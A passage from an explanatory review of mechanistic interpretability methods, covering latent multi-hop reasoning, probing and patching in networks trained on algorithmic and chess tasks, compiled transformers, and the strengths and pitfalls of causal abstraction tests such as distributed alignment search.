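with $g$ and $h$ defined in the same way for $c$ and $d$. The next layer combines them:

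$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

The sum inside the last ReLU is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 if both pairs differ and 0 if only one does, so the final answer depends on the intermediate results. But a trained cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output with no active features in the later layer. Its early features responded to whole combinations of inputs and produced the final answer directly.

Training encourages such shortcuts because it penalizes active features but adds little penalty when an active feature writes to one more layer. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder had over three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, whereas transcoders restricted to one layer each had roughly equal numbers across layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes the evidence from real language models as preliminary.

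This flaw tends to hide intermediate steps, so it casts little doubt on the Texas step, which the swap confirmed in Haiku itself. It gives more reason to doubt the direct route from Dallas to Austin, part of which could be a two-step computation that the transcoder has compressed into one.

### Longer chains and newer models

Tests with controlled facts suggest that this ability is fragile. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, so the models couldn't have memorized the combined answers. They failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with a natural one. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), other models answered direct questions about people's birth years with at least 99.1% accuracy. When finding the year required going through another person, most guessed almost at random.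 Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared after 500 tokens of unrelated text.

The form of the intermediate result, or bridge, may be part of the problem. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used two-step questions whose bridge had never appeared in a two-step training example. Standard and looped transformers answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen then designed looped models that pass the bridge to the second loop as a token embedding, the form in which early layers normally receive a name. Two of three versions answered almost perfectly when trained only on answers. With ordinary training on every token, accuracy rose and then fell, even though the model still recalled both facts. The near-perfect results fit Biran and colleagues' finding that a bridge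 can become useful when earlier layers process it again.

Large commercial models do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, and required an immediate answer with no written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. If each additional step succeeded independently, Gemini's three-step score would be about 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Accuracy alone can't show how the models combine the facts or whether they find them in order.

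Evidence from inside models is mixed on whether they infer the bridge before the answer. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) found signs that Gemma 2 27B infers a bridge first when it has to work out a two-step relation from examples. But Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found that the order can reverse for longer chains. They applied Patchscopes to correctly answered questions with two to four steps from MQuAKE. For four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer first appeared at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge appeared at the subject (layer 5.6). They saw no reversal in two-step questions, and in GPT-J the answer to four-step questions still came after the first bridge (layer 9.5 against 5.4).

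Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related entities at once, at several positions, and that later attention selects among them. That would explain the early answers without a chain of completed steps. Alternatively, the words near the end of a question may activate a few common answers, and Patchscopes may sometimes decode the right one before the model has computed anything that justifies choosing it.

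Either way, an early answer doesn't need extra layers for each extra fact, which helps explain why Csordás and colleagues found no increase in depth on MQuAKE. Their result is also compatible with a real two-step computation. Recalling a single fact already uses early layers for the subject and later layers for the attribute, and the route that Biran and colleagues describe fits into much the same range of layers. Because the number of layers is fixed, a model that finds the bridge too late can't add layers for the remaining step and may give a wrong answer.

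## Networks trained on tasks with a known procedure

When a task has a known procedure, researchers can write down the intermediate results in advance, calculate them for every input, and check whether the network contains and uses them. Researchers who study how a model connects Dallas to Austin, by contrast, have to guess which intermediate results to look for. Even with a known procedure, a network that fails the test may still follow another procedure, because several can usually produce the same answers.

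Such tests have had mixed results. In one network, probes found the expected intermediate results where they didn't affect the answer. In another, each layer carried out one step.

### Finding one digit of a number

Darade and Thorat used the task of finding the digit at position $D$ of a number $N$ written in base $B$. The expected procedure is to compute $B^D$, divide $N$ by it, round the quotient down and take the remainder after division by $B$.

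Three 10-layer models were trained from different random starting weights, with numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base left out of training.

The prompt gives $N$, then $B$, then $D$, with one position for each character. Because $D$ comes last, attention can bring information about $N$ and $B$ to its position, making it a natural place for the calculation. Linear probes seemed to confirm this. At the $D$ position, they recovered the power best at layer 0, the first layer ($R^2$ = 1.00, where 1 is a perfect prediction), and the quotient best at layer 2 ($R^2$ = 0.96). They recovered the final answer best at layer 9, at an output position ($R^2$ = 0.94). The peaks therefore came in the order of the procedure.

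The inputs alone don't explain these scores. A linear regression on the three raw numbers reached only 0.25 for the power and 0.50 for the quotient. But probes on untrained networks sometimes did nearly as well as probes on trained ones. For the quotient, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect score.

To find out what the model uses, Darade and Thorat first blocked attention from the output positions to the $D$ position in some layers.

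| Layers blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0 and 1 | 73.08% |
| 0 to 2 | 55.85% |
| 4 to 9 | 99.75% |
| 2 to 9 | 91.04% |
| 1 to 9 | 35.06% |
| All | 32.06% |

The early reads matter most, especially the one in layer 1, which comes before the point where probes recover the quotient best. This doesn't show what the output positions read there, because probes could already recover the quotient quite well from earlier states.

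The researchers got a clearer result from patching. In every layer, they replaced what the output positions read from the $D$ position with what those positions would have read in a donor run, and left everything else unchanged. The example donors in the table are invented for a recipient with $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, whose answer is 15. The results are averages over the three models.

| Donor differs only in | Example donor | Donor's answer | Result of the patch |
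|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ | $N = 100$ | 6 | Recipient's own answer in 100% of cases |
| $B$ | $B = 20$ | 12 | Recipient's own answer in 100% of cases |
| $D$ | $D = 2$ | 0 | Donor's answer in 99.84% of cases |

A donor with a different $N$ has a different quotient, and a donor with a different $B$ also has a different power unless $D$ is 0. If the output positions took the quotient or the power from the $D$ position, these patches should have changed some answers. The output positions take only the digit position from there. Patching layer 1 alone produced the donor's answer in 67.63% of cases, so other layers carry some of this information too.

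The quotient might still form elsewhere in the prompt, so the researchers also looked for a small set of attention connections sufficient for the task. They worked backward from the output and kept the connections whose removal clearly lowered accuracy. The reduced network used about 28% of the possible links between positions and reached 93.40% accuracy. In it, $N$, $B$ and $D$ traveled mostly by separate routes until they reached the output positions. Of the 18 links that appeared in any of the three models, 17 appeared in all three. Other sets of connections may also be sufficient, and the removed connections may account for the 6 points of accuracy lost.

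The patching experiment tested only one route in small models, although a 5-layer model gave nearly the same results. Darade and Thorat didn't work out how the output positions combine $N$, $B$ and $D$. Those positions could calculate the power and the quotient themselves, or follow another exact procedure. The experiment does show that probes can find the right quantities in the right order at a position that doesn't pass them on. Darade and Thorat suggest that, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, a calculation that is useful at the output may also run at the $D$ position, where its result has no effect.

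### Adding numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. They found a procedure in its weights that is very different from the obvious one of adding the numbers and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more.

The network treats numbers as angles, like hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270° and 5 is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, which points the same way as 60°, or 2 o'clock. For modulus 113, the network represents each input by the cosine and sine of its angle at a few frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the angles are $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$. The attention and MLP sublayers then combine their cosines and sines into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, for example by

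$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta.$$

The output matrix gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is approximately a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the frequencies $w_k$. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

One frequency wouldn't separate the answers well. With $k = 14$ alone, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network mainly uses five frequencies, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is 8 too high would score about 1.4.

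Nanda and colleagues found that the matrix that converts MLP activations into scores uses almost only ten directions in them, one cosine and one sine for each frequency. Along these directions, the cosine or sine of the summed angle explained 93 to 98% of the variation in the activations. Removing the ten directions raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than the roughly 4.73 expected from guessing evenly among the 113 answers. Keeping only those directions halved the original loss.

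This is stronger evidence than an ablation alone, because the weights also show what the output matrix does with the summed angles. The network hardly uses the residual connection around the MLP, so the information has to pass through these activations. The procedure therefore has real steps, each using the result of the one before, but they all take place within a single layer and the matrices around it rather than in successive layers. A researcher who had tested only the obvious procedure would have looked for the wrong intermediate result.

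Other networks may solve the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism, and that one-layer MLPs use many more frequencies than one-layer transformers.

### One level of a tree per layer

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found a closer match between layers and steps in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*. They gave a 6-layer transformer the connections of a branching tree in random order, with the root as the starting point and the end of one branch as the goal. The model had to write out the path from root to goal, and did so correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

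Suppose the path is 3, 8, 5, 11. To choose the first step from 3, the network works backward from 11 to identify the branch that leads there. Layer 1 stores the two ends of each connection together and copies the goal, 11, to the last position. The attention head in layer 2 then attends to the connection that leads to 11 and copies its other end, 5. The head in layer 3 does the same for 5 and copies 8, which is the right first step.

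To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on another tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head passes on only that node, the replacement should not lower performance. For paths of up to five steps, the model kept close to 100% of its performance. Replacing the output of a head that has no effect would give the same result. But each layer has only one head, and information about the tree can reach the last position only through attention, so some of these heads must supply the path.

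For longer paths, the description still fitted most of the behavior of the heads in the first four layers, but not that of the heads in the last two. The network has too few layers to climb such paths one step at a time, and it also climbs from several other positions at once and combines the partial paths. A single chain with one step per layer therefore describes the network only on some inputs.

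### Looking ahead in chess

No one can list every intermediate result that a strong chess network should compute, but if the network looks ahead, later moves must at least affect its choice of the first one. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested for this effect in the network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, without the search program that normally runs with it. The network has 15 layers, receives one board position, and gives a probability for every legal move. It keeps a separate state for each of the 64 squares, so a natural place to look for information about a move is the square where the piece lands.

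In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead to the third move, its state at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. For each one, they made a slightly altered board that changed Leela's choice of move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied internal states from Leela's run on the altered board into its run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time.

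At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square lowered them by only 0.55. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's square in the middle layers, and the first move's square in the final layers.

An attention head in layer 12 seems to carry some of this information from the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands. Zeroing the single attention weight between those squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. A probe also predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained network.

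This is good evidence that information about a later move helps determine the first one. But these experiments only damage that information. A stronger test would insert a different future move and check whether the network plays a first move that prepares for it. The experiments also use puzzles where looking ahead is especially useful. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead and about several lines of play, but that this depends heavily on the position.

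### When a later layer overrides the right move

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move the same network would choose after each layer. They adapted the logit lens by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero, then played the resulting versions of the network against one another.

Playing strength rose unevenly, from an Elo rating of 351 for the input to 993 after layer 5, only 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. Until the last few layers, the ranking of moves barely correlated with the final ranking, so the network doesn't seem to gradually refine one early choice. The lens may misread some middle states, but the improvement in play suggests that its output isn't meaningless.

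In 8,648 puzzles, the lens found the right solution at some middle layer, but the full network chose another move. A lens that reads many layers will sometimes find the right move by chance, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests for look-ahead on these puzzles. The effects were similar to those for solved puzzles, but somewhat smaller. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the right move still ranked first just before the final MLP.

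Most of these puzzles require a sacrifice, but late layers increasingly favor safe moves. To test whether this preference causes the errors, the researchers shifted the state at layer 13 in a direction that makes the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

Part of that success may come from making the network play more boldly in general, which helps on puzzles that reward bold moves. In a broader collection, the network with the same change solved 62.4% of the puzzles that a middle layer had originally solved but the full network hadn't, compared with 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. This difference is better evidence that the network had often found the right move and that later layers overrode it. A network can therefore run a procedure that affects its output without determining its final answer.

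Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found that a newer version of Leela evaluates candidate moves along largely parallel routes. Information about each move gradually gathers at the squares where the piece starts and lands. The design partly explains this, because the network calculates a move's score from the final states of just those two squares.

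### Transformers built from a program

With a trained network, researchers can't compare their interpretation with a known correct one. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) made such comparisons possible with a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without training. Operations on single positions become MLPs, and operations that combine positions become attention heads. The compiler gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and places each operation in a layer after the ones it depends on.

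One of their programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It first marks each "x" with a 1 and then averages the marks up to each position. For the input "xacx", the values are as follows.

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark, from the MLP in layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction, from attention in layer 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The attention sublayer in layer 1 and the MLP in layer 2 do nothing. They are there only because every transformer layer has both parts.

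Probing and patching can disagree here about where the first step happens. A linear probe could read the marks perfectly from the initial state, because each kind of token already has its own slot there, so probing would place the step too early. Patching would place it correctly. Changing the second mark from 0 to 1 after layer 1 would change the fractions to 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4, as expected from the program. Changing the token's own slot at that point would not affect the fractions.

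Even when the computation is known, its description depends on which variables a researcher chooses. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) illustrates this with a model that must detect an A followed by a B. The output can simply add a variable that records the whole pair, but if separate variables record the A and the B, the output depends on their product. The paper compares both kinds of description in networks compiled with Tracr.

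Compiled networks also differ from trained ones in that most of their weights and activations are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point this out in *InterpBench* and warn that a method that works on compiled networks may fail on others. They therefore trained 86 networks, more realistic than compiled ones, to follow known procedures, and used some of them to compare five methods that search for the important parts of a network. A gradient-based approximation to patching did poorly, while a method that tests connections with real interventions did well.

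In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, to set the weights of transformers for 13 algorithmic tasks without training them. The networks answered every test question correctly. To find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, one network repeatedly replaces the pair $(A, B)$ with $(|A-B|, \min(A, B))$. Starting from 18 and 12, this gives (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and finally (6, 0), so the answer is 6. The network reuses the same small block throughout, and each application of the block carries out one step of the algorithm.

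### Recovering a program from a trained network

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction. They took small transformers trained on tasks in the usual way and rewrote each as a program in a language similar to the one Tracr compiles. They then removed every part of the program that had little effect on the output, and counted the result as a success if it matched the network on at least 90% of inputs.

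Two models, one with a single layer and one with four, were trained to find the most common character in a text. The full program for the 4-layer model had over 16 million lines because it listed every path through the network. After pruning, the two models had equivalent three-line programs, which count the characters and choose the most frequent one. The 4-layer model therefore doesn't need four steps, and the number of layers is a poor guide to the length of the procedure.

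Huang and colleagues recovered programs only from models that still worked on inputs up to three times as long as those in training. Among these models, they recovered programs for all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of 14 formal-language tasks. The models for six tasks failed on longer inputs. These models may rely on shortcuts that no short program can express, although the method could also miss a procedure that is hard to write in its language. Darade and Thorat tested their networks only on numbers within the trained range, so the networks' high accuracy doesn't establish whether they learned a general procedure for finding digits.

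## Testing a whole procedure by matching interventions

Researchers who write a procedure out exactly can calculate what its answer should become when an intermediate result changes. They can then make the corresponding change inside a network and check whether the network gives that answer. Causal abstraction is the theory behind these tests. The tests come closer than ordinary patching to testing a staged reading, because the procedure has to predict the exact output, not just a shift toward the donor's output. But a network can pass without following the procedure, particularly when researchers use a flexible method to search for the activations to change.

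### The same swap in a network and a procedure

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables with a rule that computes each one from the others. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value, and the variables that depend on it are recomputed. A short procedure is a causal model, and so is a neural network, whose variables are its activations. Roughly, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network if each variable in the procedure corresponds to some part of the network and matching interventions on the two always have matching effects.

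A post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that correctly adds three numbers. The proposed procedure adds the first two and then the third:

$$S = x_1 + x_2, \qquad y = S + x_3.$$

For the inputs 1, 3 and 5, the partial sum $S$ is 4 and the answer is 9. For 4, 5 and 6, the partial sum is 9 and the answer is 15. If we insert the partial sum from 4, 5 and 6 into the procedure's run on 1, 3 and 5, the answer becomes 9 + 5 = 14.

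An interchange intervention makes the same swap in the network. The researcher chooses a site, a set of activations thought to hold $S$, copies its values from the run on 4, 5 and 6 into the run on 1, 3 and 5, and checks whether the network now outputs 14. Neither run gives 14 on its own, so general damage to the network or a copy of the donor's final answer would be unlikely to produce it. If the site held something other than $S$, the output would be different.

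| What the site carries | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| Sum of the last two | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| Sum of the first and third | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| The finished answer | 15 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 9 |

Some donors don't help distinguish these cases. With 4, 3 and 8 as the donor, adding the first two numbers first predicts 7 + 5 = 12, and adding the last two first predicts 1 + 11 = 12. The test is informative only if it includes pairs of inputs for which rival procedures predict different outputs.

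The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines as the proportion of input pairs for which the two outputs agree. For a set $\mathcal{D}$ of recipients $x$ and donors $x'$, it is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x,\,x') \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{\text{site} \leftarrow x'}(x) = A_{S \leftarrow x'}(x)\,\big],$$

where $N$ is the network, $A$ the procedure, and each arrow means that the site or variable takes the value it has on $x'$. A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still score poorly. A high score also depends on the choice of pairs. If the swap should leave the answer unchanged in half of them, a site with no effect at all scores 50%.

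### What a match leaves open

Suppose the network's hidden layer copies the three inputs into three activations, its output layer adds them all at once, and we use the first two activations as the site for $S$. After the swap, the hidden layer holds 4, 5 and 5, and the output is 14, as the procedure predicts. The output matches the prediction for every pair of inputs, so the accuracy is 100% even though the hidden layer contains no partial sum. If we use the last two activations as the site instead, accuracy for the rival order is also 100%.

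The match shows that the output depends on the two activations only through their sum, but not that an earlier layer has already added them. To check that, a researcher can try to change one of the first two numbers alone, which no swap in the hidden layer could do if the layer had already replaced them with their sum. In this network, copying only the first activation gives 4 + 3 + 5 = 12, so the two numbers are still separate.

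Causal scrubbing, a related test, uses swaps that should have no effect. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes it as testing a hypothesis by resampling in ways that preserve behavior, and credits it to Chan and colleagues (2022). For example, the inputs 2, 2 and 9 have the same first partial sum as 1, 3 and 5, namely 4. If a site carries only that sum, copying its activations from the first run into the second should leave the answer at 9. If it carries the sum of the last two numbers instead, the answer becomes 12. Brinkmann and colleagues made this type of swap in their tree-searching transformer, replacing a head's output with its output on another tree that had the same node at the relevant height. A site that has no effect on the answer also passes this test, so these swaps are most useful alongside others that should change the answer.

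### Distributed alignment search

A trained network rarely keeps a variable in a few neurons of its own. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore looks for directions in the state that behave like the variable. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, it rotates the states from both runs, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back before the network continues. If $h$ is the recipient's state and $h'$ the donor's, the new state is

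$$\hat h = R^\top\big[(I - D)\,R h + D\,R h'\big],$$

where $R$ is the rotation, $I$ leaves a vector unchanged, and $D$ keeps only the coordinates to be swapped.

In the network that copies its inputs, one rotation gives the coordinates $(h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$, $(h_1 - h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $h_3$. For the recipient these are $4/\sqrt{2}$, $-2/\sqrt{2}$ and 5. Replacing the first with the donor's $9/\sqrt{2}$ and rotating back gives the state (3.5, 5.5, 5), which adds up to 14. Using another rotation and swapping the coordinate $(h_2 + h_3)/\sqrt{2}$ instead gives (1, 4.5, 6.5), which adds up to 12, the answer under the other order. So restricting the swap to a single direction doesn't determine the order either.

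Training leaves the network's weights fixed and adjusts only the rotation. If $c_k$ is the answer that the procedure gives after the swap in example $k$, DAS minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p\big(c_k \mid x_k, \hat h_k\big).$$

Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs. The search optimizes the rotation to produce the right outputs by any means, so a successful search shows that some directions can control the answer as the procedure predicts. Critics mainly question whether the network uses those directions the same way when nobody intervenes.

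### Routes that only the intervention opens

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a small network in which a swap succeeds for the wrong reason. On input $x$, the network's hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$ and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first hidden unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

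Take 3 as the recipient and 7 as the donor. Swapping the first unit or the second unit alone changes nothing. But swapping along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

$$h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v = (5, 2, 3),$$

and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, exactly the donor's. The swap uses the difference between the two runs in the first unit to switch on the second.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on sentences like Zhang and Nanda's, in which John gives a book to Mary and the model must supply her name. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little. DAS nevertheless found a direction in the MLP's hidden activations that seemed to carry the position. Makelov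 and colleagues compared it with a direction that DAS found in the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it favors the wrong name.

| What they swapped | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
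| That direction, minus the part that later computation ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state at that site | −8% | 123.6% |

Makelov and colleagues swapped activations along a direction in the MLP, but most of the effect disappeared when they removed a part of the direction that can't influence anything by itself. Swapping all the hidden activations, including everything along that direction, made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, all three swaps worked. The researchers also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so such a direction can exist without training the MLP.

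The MLP swap changed the model's first choice in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction. The MLP swap would have failed a test that counted only changed answers. But a single component in a language model often supplies only part of an answer, and researchers who study components one at a time tend to accept partial effects.

Their explanation also applies to the editing method ROME, which Hase and colleagues found can change a fact even by editing layers that don't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL by interventions along single directions. When they removed the part of each direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, the success score fell below 0.001. An edit can thus open a dormant route in a layer that had no role in recalling the fact.

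*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argued that using directions that later layers ignore doesn't necessarily make an intervention misleading. A real representation may lie partly in those directions. Suppose the state is $(s, s)$ and later layers read only the second number. The state varies along the direction $(1, 1)$, although changing the first number has no effect on later layers.

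This is a good objection to rejecting every direction with an ignored part, but it doesn't justify accepting the MLP direction. In the $(s, s)$ example, swapping the second number alone works just as well, and so does swapping the whole state, whereas the MLP direction failed both comparisons. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction in their small network is somewhat artificial, because rotating its hidden layer would make the misleading direction look like the genuine one. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. They also consider whether the MLP contains two representations of the position whose effects normally cancel, but find it implausible that this would happen in so many layers.

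### A map flexible enough to fit any procedure

DAS uses rotations because many researchers think that networks represent concepts as directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and a network could represent a variable in a more complicated way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the rotation becomes any reversible function. They proved that a network then matches any procedure for its task, given five assumptions:

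1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs lead to different states at every layer.
3. At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the procedure, with a neuron for each variable in the right order and a spare one in every layer.
5. The network solves the task on every input.

Because no layer loses information, the input can always be determined from the state. A sufficiently flexible function can therefore compute which variable values a swap has combined, compute the procedure's answer for that combination, and produce a state that makes the network output that answer. The function then carries out the procedure, and the network only has to pass on the result.

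Their experiments show that training can find such functions. They used reversible neural networks as maps and tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the task with two names. The proposed procedure first determines the order in which the names appear and then picks one. Untrained models with random weights can't do the task, yet the maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on them. The problem therefore extends beyond the cases covered by the theorem, since an untrained network violates its fifth assumption.

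The choice of map also changed where an intermediate result seemed to be. Sutter and colleagues trained a three-layer network to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The natural procedure is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results. When the map was a rotation, accuracy for these intermediate results fell substantially in the third layer, as one might expect if the network had combined them by then. With a flexible map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. So a claim about which layer finishes a step can depend as much on the map as on the network.

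Despite the perfect scores, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in the map's training, which suggests the map had learned about particular names instead of finding a general variable. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and during training their scores roughly tracked the model's. Sutter and colleagues think this intuitively favors rotations but say they can't justify the intuition formally. A rotation sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task. Probes raised the same difficulty, and researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

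### Linear maps can mislead too

One response is to allow only linear maps, but *Parasite Features* shows that this isn't always enough. Suppose one direction separates inputs by some property, and a second, unrelated direction shifts the output one way or the other. A linear map can connect the two, so that a difference along the first produces a shift along the second.

For any invertible linear map, swapping one coordinate gives

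$$\hat h = h + (a \cdot h' - a \cdot h)\,w, \qquad a \cdot w = 1,$$

where $a$ is the direction that the swap reads and $w$ is the direction that it writes. In a rotation the two are the same. In a general linear map they can differ, and $w$ can be long.

Suppose a model's state has a number $d$, which is 1 when an addition involves a carry and −1 when it doesn't. No later step uses $d$. A second number, $s$, is normally 0, but the answer drops by ten if $s$ falls below −8. With $a = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 5)$, a swap from a donor without a carry changes $(d, s)$ by −2 × (1, 5) = (−2, −10). The answer drops by ten, as if the swap had removed the carry, although the model never connects $d$ with $s$. A swap using a rotation couldn't do this, because here it could change $s$ by at most 1.

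Sutter and colleagues found what looks like a real example in Llama 3.1 8B. The model correctly adds 27 and 64, which involves a carry, to get 91. Inserting the value of the carry variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer to 81. The researchers couldn't find such a variable with rotations alone, but they found one with high accuracy using a rotation followed by a general linear map on two coordinates. When they removed both coordinates from the state, however, the model still solved 98.8% of additions, compared with 99.1% normally and an average of 99.12% after removing two random coordinates. Other components may have compensated for the loss, so the ablation doesn't prove that the model ignores these coordinates.

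They also moved the state around the plane of these two coordinates and recorded the answers. Inputs with and without a carry were far apart along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For a genuine variable, subject-verb agreement in number, each type of input already lay in the region that produced its own output. They also used the carry direction to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would not be expected to do. This is strong evidence that the map had joined two unrelated directions, though the model may still represent the carry in some other way.

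The same method made Pythia 1B appear to follow a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". A search that can fit this rule could presumably also fit false rules that are more plausible. Trying to fit a rule known to be false is therefore a useful control.

### Several procedures in one network

Even without a learned map, a network can match more than one procedure. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every set of neurons as a site. Both of the procedures they tested reached a perfect score, each at several sites. They also found many parts of the network that could compute XOR by themselves, and more than one consistent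 interpretation of each part.

This can happen with two procedures for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. The other checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. Take the inputs 1 and 0 as the recipient and 1 and 1 as the donor. Replacing the recipient's result for "at least one is 1" with the donor's leaves the answer at 1, while replacing its result for "the first is 1 and the second is 0" changes the answer to 0. No single site can match both predictions, but two different sites in the same network can each match one.

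XOR is an easy test to pass because it has only four possible inputs, which give 16 combinations of donor and recipient, and its output can take only two values. A richer task would rule out more procedures, although a larger network would also have more sites to search. Showing which step comes first takes more than an explanation that lets researchers predict and control a network, though Méloux and colleagues suggest that some researchers may be content with any such explanation. In the network that copies three numbers, for example, both orders of addition match perfectly, but the hidden layer hasn't yet added any of the numbers.

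### States that ordinary inputs never produce

If the adding network receives only whole numbers, no input can produce the state (3.5, 5.5, 5). The swap is still harmless because the output layer only adds. Grant and colleagues proved that swapping coordinates will eventually create unnatural states unless the natural ones fill a box aligned with those coordinates. They also compared natural and altered states in language models for three methods, including DAS. For each method, the two sets differed more than natural states differ among themselves.

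They also built a circuit in which an unnatural state is not harmless. One of its units computes

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4).$$

States of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and states of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs zero for all four. To change a state from class B to class A, the experimenter adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit now outputs 0.5. The circuit classifies the new state as A, but only because of a unit that no real member of class A activates.

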